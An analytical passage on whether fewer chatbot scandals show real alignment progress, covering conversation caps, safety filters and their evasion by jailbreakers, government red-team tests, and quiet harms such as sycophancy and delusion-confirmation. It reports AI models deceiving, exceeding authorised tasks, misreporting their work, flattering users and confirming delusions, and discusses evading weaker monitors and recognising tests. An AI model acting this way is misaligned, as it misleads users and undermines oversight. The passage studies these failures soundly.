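Bing's outbursts dropped out of the news faster than Microsoft could have retrained the model. *The New York Times* published Roose's conversation on 16 February 2023. Early the next day, Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Microsoft was considering limits on the chatbot, which had told another journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". Microsoft imposed limits that day, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. They allowed users five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn.

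After the fifth turn, Bing now asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the old conversation so that it couldn't influence the next reply. This limit would have ended Roose's two-hour conversation with Sydney within minutes. It made little difference to most people because, by Microsoft's count, the vast majority found their answer within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

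Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, and planned to raise the daily limit to 100, Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported. Many users had asked for longer chats. Microsoft wrote that it had imposed the caps because of "a handful of cases".

Bing also had the filter that deleted one of Sydney's destructive lists and missed the next. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), when a classifier flagged a message or a reply, Bing might withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

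The model that answered users on 18 February must have been almost the same one that had declared its love to Roose on the 14th. Microsoft was changing Bing daily during the preview, and reporters may have tired of the story, so the caps may not be the only reason the scandals declined. But Microsoft and Parakhin had both traced the trouble to long conversations, which the caps prevented. The earlier Bayesian calculation put the chance that scandals would decline without any change in the model at 0.8, and this episode is a reason to keep that number fairly high.

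### From the message to the reply

A message to a flagship assistant may now pass through half a dozen safeguards, starting with the system prompt. The main advantage of a system prompt is that a company can rewrite it in an afternoon, and every conversation that starts afterwards will include the new version. Anthropic could use one to improve Mythos 5's replies about suicide while it worked on a training fix. But xAI's edits to Grok's instructions show that a bad change takes effect just as fast.

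An input filter checks the message before the model replies. This avoids generating an answer that nobody will see, but the filter can't check the answer itself, and an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful one.

A company that runs several models can also route a questionable message to a more cautious model. The user still gets an answer and may not notice that a different model wrote it. Routing can make a product look better behaved than its main model, because the main model doesn't answer the messages it is most likely to handle badly.

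An output filter checks the model's reply. Checking the whole reply before displaying it makes the user wait, but if the check comes after the text is displayed, as with Bing's filter, the user may already have filmed the screen. Some newer filters run while the model is writing. At each token they estimate the chance that the complete reply will be harmful, and they cut the reply off once that estimate passes a threshold.

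Banning users is the last resort, after limits on conversation length. Microsoft required people to sign in with a Microsoft account for full access to the new Bing, partly so that it could act against those who broke its rules. A ban changes who uses the chatbot, but not the model or its filters. When fewer people try to provoke the chatbot, its overall failure rate can fall sharply, as in the earlier invented example.

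### What a modern filter catches and costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a list of rules in plain language, which they also call a constitution, though it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and software adds paraphrased, translated and disguised versions. The researchers then train another language model to tell the permitted examples from the forbidden ones. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without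 retraining the assistant.

Anthropic first tested a prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people, explained the system's design to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across a whole subject. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

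A revised version was far more practical. Against thousands of machine-made attacks seeking answers to chemical-weapons questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent by itself and more than 95 per cent with the filters. The filters therefore stopped about 94 of every 100 attacks that would have got past the model. They also raised refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the assistant by 23.7 per cent.

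Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the human attackers' prompts to separate the effect of training from that of filtering. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and the trained version to about 14 per cent. An input filter lowered the figure to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Training made little difference in this comparison, but the attackers had written the prompts to get past a filter, often by making a question sound harmless. Training works far better against plain harmful requests, of which the trained Llama model answered only 1.5 per cent.

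Attackers later found ways to disguise a request so that neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by replacing the two filters with a single classifier that checks the reply together with the question. This was stronger but needed 50 per cent more computing. To save money, they then put a linear probe in front of it, the same kind of simple classifier Zhang and colleagues had applied to open models. The probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check.

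The table compares the successive versions, starting with Anthropic's later build of the 2025 design. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
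| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the final system's gain in strength. If the final system were no stronger than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be almost a half. Even at the first version's rate, that chance would be about 12 per cent. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but outside experts using automated tools and considerable effort found some for the earlier one.

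A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is negligible for most users, but among a million messages a day it would mean 500 refusals. If ten of those million messages were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms. The refusals would also fall on a small group of people. If 1 per cent of messages concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, one in 20 of those messages would be refused. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A company that wanted to avoid lurid screenshots might accept many such cases, because refusals rarely make the news.

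These filters guard against failures such as explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the table of scandals includes none of that kind. The two papers show that a filter can be effective and inexpensive to run, but they don't measure whether one could have blocked Sydney's notorious replies.

Anthropic's method could in principle filter threats and declarations of love too, given a suitable list of rules, but deciding which ones to block would be harder. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a subject is easier to guard when it has few legitimate uses, and declarations of love have many, in fiction, role-play and help with wedding speeches. A filter strict enough to stop every unwelcome one would disrupt many harmless conversations. It therefore seems more likely that training, together with limits such as Bing's, accounts for most of the reduction in failures of conduct, and that filters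 matter most for weapons and other subjects with a clear boundary.

### One failure in 20,000 conversations

Users see only the failures that get past the filter, so a good filter can make up for a worse model. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations and its filter catches 95 per cent of failures, users see one failure in 20,000 conversations. They see the same rate from a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations and has a filter that catches half. The public can't tell these two products apart, but without filters the first would fail ten times as often as the second.

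A model could improve without users seeing fewer failures. Suppose a model produces 100 failures in 100,000 conversations, 95 blatant and five subtle, and a filter catches all the blatant ones but none of the subtle ones. Users see five failures. The company then trains away 90 of the blatant failures. Over the same number of conversations, the improved model fails ten times, and the filter catches only half of those failures, so users still see five.

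Real cases won't be this neat, but some overlap is likely, because raters and filters both work best on failures that are easy to recognise. A filter can therefore hide real improvement in a model as well as the lack of it. Its catch rate can also fall, as it did here from 95 to 50 per cent, even if the filter hasn't changed.

Harmful replies can go unblocked for ordinary reasons. During Anthropic's test of its prototype, a fault in the surrounding software let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. One attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the fault. A request can also fall outside the subjects a filter covers, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter.

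A company could settle the question for its own products by publishing, for the same model, how often it fails without filters and how many of those failures the filters catch. Anthropic has published something close to each figure, but its audit of Mythos 5.1 covers many kinds of misconduct, while its classifier results cover weapons and come from older models.

### Tests by governments and others

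The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two attempts to break the safeguards of leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same on the second system took more than seven hours and required a new method.

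The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not establish the general trend that the wording suggests. The Institute bypassed the safeguards on both systems, and it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

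Protection also varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. A single system could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly any safer, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributed the differences in resistance mainly to the effort and money that companies had put into their defences. If that is right, companies have to build resistance to misuse for each subject and can't rely on better models to provide it.

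More recent tests support the same conclusion. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible plans for violent attacks, two with explosives and two against the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but a person might have needed weeks or months to assemble it into plans.

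In every case the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The test therefore covers at least three of the layers described above, though it can't show whether a given refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot, so the results show that such failures were possible but not how often they happen. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

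The result fits the UK finding that defences are weaker outside biology, but the biology defences are not secure either. The Next Web reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88 per cent. That seems hard to reconcile with the seven hours of expert work the UK testers needed. The difference may be partly because the UK testers used a stricter standard, counting only methods that worked across many requests and gave answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's.

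In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. The results differed greatly between companies. Claude discouraged violence 76 per cent of the time, while Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent.

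Few of these failures turned into scandals about a particular assistant. GAO did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, and it withheld details that could help an attacker. Careful testers have good reason to withhold this information, but the public then has no shocking screenshot to share or product to blame. Someone counting only scandals would have missed a serious failure in all four chatbots.

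### The model that OpenAI did not release

A company can also withhold a whole model from the public. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the following month, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what someone had asked it to do without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how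 it reported its own actions.

Releasing the model might not have caused a scandal like Sydney's, because a false report about a finished task is much harder to spot than a chatbot's declaration of love. Many users would have believed such a report.

Release decisions affect the public record differently from filters, because the models that pass a company's tests behave better on average. Suppose half of the models a company trains fail once in 1,000 conversations and the other half once in 10,000. Its tests reject nine in ten of the worse models and, by mistake, one in ten of the better ones. The models it trains fail about once in 1,800 conversations on average, but the models it releases fail about once in 5,300. Users therefore get models that would behave better even with the filters switched off, although the company has not become any better at training.

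The method is only as good as its tests, so a model that recognises them may pass despite being unsafe. It also doesn't protect employees who use a model before the release decision. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Outsiders therefore cannot know how many other models companies have quietly dropped, or how bad those models were.

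### Whether this counts as alignment progress

One can reasonably count better filtering as alignment progress, because the AI system that is supposed to behave well is everything the company runs, including the filters. People who use ChatGPT never deal with its model alone. A filter that blocks a threatening reply also keeps it from frightening the user.

The argument is strongest for misuse. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's test succeeded by making a dangerous question sound innocent. Even a model with an excellent disposition could answer such a question, as a helpful chemistry teacher might, because nothing in the question reveals the asker's purpose. A filter trained on thousands of disguised questions is more likely to recognise the disguise. Even an imperfect filter can delay a dangerous ability from becoming easily and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this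 delay an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and others time to prepare.

The first argument for answering no is that a filter leaves the model itself unchanged. A filter can look for a danger only after someone has named it, and it must be able to interpret what the model writes. The Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse with the attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring program can't follow. A model trying to avoid detection could exploit the same gap. Hubinger and others who worry mainly about future systems see a method that depends on a weaker program understanding a stronger one as a poor foundation.

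The two sides are partly answering different questions. Filters should count in full when predicting how often ChatGPT's users will see something vile next month, but they should get very little weight when predicting how the same model would behave in a new product, before anyone has built filters for it. Whether fewer scandals show better dispositions depends on the second question, and filters mostly obscure the answer to it.

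Release decisions have a somewhat better claim to count as alignment progress, since they do change which dispositions the public encounters. But OpenAI's decision about Astra is better evidence of the company's caution than of its skill at alignment, because the company had just trained a model that was more deceptive in its own tests than the previous one.

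## Failures too quiet to become scandals: flattery, delusion and private harm

Roose published his conversation with Sydney because it disturbed him. A lonely user might have enjoyed the same declarations of love and told nobody. A bad reply is less likely to become a scandal when the person reading it enjoys it, and many bad replies are pleasant to read.

Flattery is the most familiar example. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of the truth or of the users' own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in how people judge replies. Someone who is told that their poor business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain. Users are also pleased when an AI agent exaggerates how much of a job it has finished, at least until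 they check the work.

Other failures develop too slowly for a screenshot to capture. A chatbot that agrees a little too readily with a frightened person may write nothing alarming in any single reply, yet after several weeks the person believes in a conspiracy. People also seldom publish their conversations about suicidal thoughts, delusions or a failing marriage. When one of these conversations goes wrong, the public usually learns of it months later, from relatives, doctors or lawyers.

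The effect on a count of scandals can be large. If users posted one in every 100 hostile replies but only one in every million harmfully flattering ones, the two kinds would yield equal numbers of screenshots even if the flattering replies were 10,000 times as common.

### The update that flattered everyone

One case of sycophancy did become a scandal, and OpenAI explained it in unusual detail. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 2 May by a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the first account. GPT-4o was then the default model, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. Another update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. Besides flattering users, the new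 version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used feedback, fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

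The ideal formula for reinforcement learning given earlier shows how this could happen. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a bad poem, and a flattering reply scores two points lower than a candid one on the main signal but three points higher on users' thumbs ratings. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before training, and β is 1, training on the main signal alone would leave it flattering the user about 12 per cent of the time. Adding the thumbs ratings at half weight would raise that to 38 per cent. Lowering the main signal's weight from 1 to 0.8 and raising that of the ratings to 0.7 would raise it again to 62 per cent, so two modest adjustments would have turned a rare fault into the usual reply.

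OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

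The A/B test would have exposed a hostile chatbot within hours, but it could hardly have exposed a flattering one, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Training on users' approval had helped make the model flattering, and OpenAI then took their approval in the test as a sign that the model was good.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks.

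The flattery became a scandal because it was strong and sudden. Hundreds of millions of people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. A smaller change, or the same change spread over a year, might never have made the news. The earlier version also had this fault, and OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

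### How goblins got into GPT-5

A harmless fault of the same kind took OpenAI much longer to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The increases did not seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures multiplied with GPT-5.4.

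Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored replies with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined. This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies, but a third of all goblin mentions appeared in other replies, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI also found that, over the course of training, the words had become more common without the Nerdy prompt by nearly the same proportion as with it.

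The tic spread partly because some of the model's own replies became demonstrations for training later versions. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and it also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding product, Codex.

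The flattery and the goblin metaphors are both evidence against the idea that post-training reaches only the surface, because neither was confined to the opening words of a refusal. In the goblin case, OpenAI rewarded a style under one prompt, and the model adopted part of it in conversations unrelated to that prompt. This evidence is limited because a favourite metaphor is a much simpler habit than honesty or kindness, and because the reused demonstrations helped spread it between settings. Still, both faults were changes in disposition that nobody at OpenAI intended.

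The cases also suggest how long a quiet fault can last. OpenAI took roughly three days to start reversing the flattery, which annoyed people. It took several months to find the source of the goblins, even though the frequency of a single unusual word is about as easy to measure as a fault can be. Misplaced reassurance is harder to detect because a word search can't find it.

### How many people a small percentage can be

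In late 2025, companies began to publish estimates of some quiet failures. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures for users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, users whose messages explicitly indicated that they might be planning or intending suicide, and users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, sometimes at the expense of other people in their lives. OpenAI had also updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these signs were and how much unsatisfactory replies had declined.

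| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad replies in real use, since August | Fall in bad replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people a week whose conversations explicitly pointed to suicidal plans or intentions.

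That figure shows how many people were in a position where a bad reply could matter a great deal, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Most of them would presumably have been in distress anyway, and a good reply may have helped some of them. Estimating the number of failures would require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly, but OpenAI published only the percentage by which bad replies had fallen in real use. A 65 per cent fall could mean a drop from 20 per cent to 7, or from 2 per cent to 0.7. If those rates applied to people rather than replies, about 84,000 users a week would still have received a bad answer in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

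The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the result considerably, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. For example, a system might find 80 per cent of the users at risk and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the others. If the true share at risk were 0.05 per cent, that system would flag about 0.14 per cent of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and about seven in ten of the flags would be wrong.

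The claimed improvements are also hard to interpret. The last column of the table is based on clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 replies, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The fall since GPT-4o (39 to 52 per cent) is smaller than the fall since August (65 to 80 per cent), although GPT-4o was the older model. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations. The August version of GPT-5 may also have handled some of these conversations worse than GPT-4o had, in which case part of the later improvement only reversed that decline.

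OpenAI's automated tests showed the largest gains. On difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent between the August and October versions of GPT-5. For emotional reliance it rose from 50 to 97 per cent, and for suicide and self-harm from 77 to 91 per cent. But OpenAI explained in an addendum to GPT-5's system card that it had built the newer tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Such a test exaggerates progress. If two models each failed on a different tenth of all conversations, and both were tested only on the older model's failures, the older model would score zero and the newer one could score 100 per cent, though neither was better overall. The smaller gain on suicide and self-harm may therefore be more realistic.

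The model may not account for all of the improvement, either. Besides retraining GPT-5, OpenAI had started routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and had added reminders to take a break. The clinicians compared the replies of different models, so their ratings are better evidence of a change in the model itself than the declines observed in real use, which may include the effect of routing.

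### Conversations that weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic looked for a broader kind of harm in its own product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment. A user is disempowered if a conversation leaves them with false beliefs about reality or value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

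To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant ones, such as most requests for help with code. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale. The researchers caution against reading their rates as precise.

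About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In these, Claude confirmed delusions or invented information. Some users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgements, with people handing their moral decisions over to Claude. One in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions, and the typical user in these kept asking what to write to a partner or relative and sent Claude's words unchanged.

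Mild versions were far more common, occurring in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations for each kind, according to Anthropic. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. Since software made up about 40 per cent of the sample, a chatbot that people used mainly for personal matters could easily have a higher overall rate than Claude.

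Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They also found signs that some users had been harmed. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action they seemed to regret. Some wrote "It wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

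These rates are much higher than the number of scandals suggests, and users' ratings help explain why. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Those who seemed to have acted on a false belief also rated their conversations above average, presumably because they still held the belief. Only users who regretted an action gave below-average ratings. A company that relied on complaints would therefore have heard about a text message the user regretted sending, but not about an imagined conspiracy the user still believed in.

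The same ratings could do damage if used as a reward in training, as they did at OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model of the kind that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. These were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. So this reward model didn't push Claude towards disempowering replies, but it did little to discourage them.

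### A rising trend and a falling one

The potential for distortion seems to have grown. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

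The timing is only weak evidence that the new models caused the rise, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out. People were also bringing Claude more personal problems, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased even within the riskiest subjects. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to report, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of those that received a rating.

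Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, though its post on the study gives no figures. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, in which clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies to people who seemed emotionally reliant on it. Encouraging such reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model could do one without the other, so neither company's evidence is a good public measure of sycophancy across generations.

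If Anthropic is right about the decline, both trends can still be real. A model that flatters half as often but gets three times as many personal questions will produce 50 per cent more harmful flattery than before. Anthropic also found that users often actively sought verdicts and instructions and seldom questioned them, so a less sycophantic model would not remove the problem entirely.

### The lawsuits over deaths

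Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best known of the lawsuits over deaths in August 2025, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT caused the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide. The legal news service MLex lists their claims as wrongful death, unfair competition, and both strict liability and negligence for a defective design and a failure to warn. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was not careless.

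In its November 2025 court answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Outside court, the company has been more willing to admit faults. In a post about users in crisis, it acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and said it was working to prevent this. It also said that some content had gone unblocked, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. Copying Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing would have cut off long conversations that many people valued.

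Other families also sued, and in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, so one court handles the steps before trial for all of them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. The coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. They can't all result from the April 2025 update, which was in use for only a few days. If the allegations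 are true, the versions that OpenAI considered normal were also dangerous for some people.

More suits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot fed his manic thinking. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A screenshot of such a schedule might have looked orderly and considerate.

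On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 describes a mistake in combining reward signals, not a plan to create dependency, though the effect on a user might be the same.

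On the same day four more people or families filed private suits, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Judging such a conversation would require reading all of it and knowing something about the boy.

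As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases were still pending and their central allegations remained unproven. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 of them, though no larger outlet seems to have given the same figure. OpenAI was also fighting a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

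The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT harms people. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would die by suicide soon after a conversation with it even if every reply had been excellent. Each well-publicised case also prompts other families to look through a relative's chats and find a lawyer. The transcripts could be much better evidence because they can show what the model wrote over weeks or months, though it is harder to establish whether its words caused a death.

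### Exchanged, or newly counted

Some people suspect that AI companies only replaced shocking failures with less noticeable ones. This is plausible, since the raters who taught models to avoid Sydney's hostility may also have taught them to flatter. On this view, the fall in scandals is hardly progress, because a user who trusts a flattering chatbot may be harmed more than one who is insulted and closes the chat.

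The order of events doesn't fit well with the theory that chatbots became flattering because they were trained to be polite. ChatGPT was already polite in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its rewards in April 2025, long after it had any hostility to train away. When OpenAI restored the earlier version, ChatGPT became less flattering and did not start threatening people. Later updates to GPT-5 also reduced bad replies to vulnerable users, by OpenAI's estimate, without bringing back anything like Sydney. If politeness required flattery, at least one of these changes should have made ChatGPT noticeably ruder. Claude doesn't fit the theory well either. The potential for distortion rose in its conversations during 2025, but the list of scandals contains no hostile outburst by Claude in any year, so there was no visible hostility for flattery to replace.

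The main alternative is that quiet failures always existed and people have only recently begun to count them. Sharma and colleagues cite research from 2023, the year of the Bing affair, which found that human feedback can encourage sycophancy. Yet OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy until after April 2025, and it did not add emotional reliance and psychosis to its standard safety tests until that October. Companies were bound to find many cases once they started looking. The lawsuits would also have come after a delay, because a family has to discover the conversations before it can sue over them.

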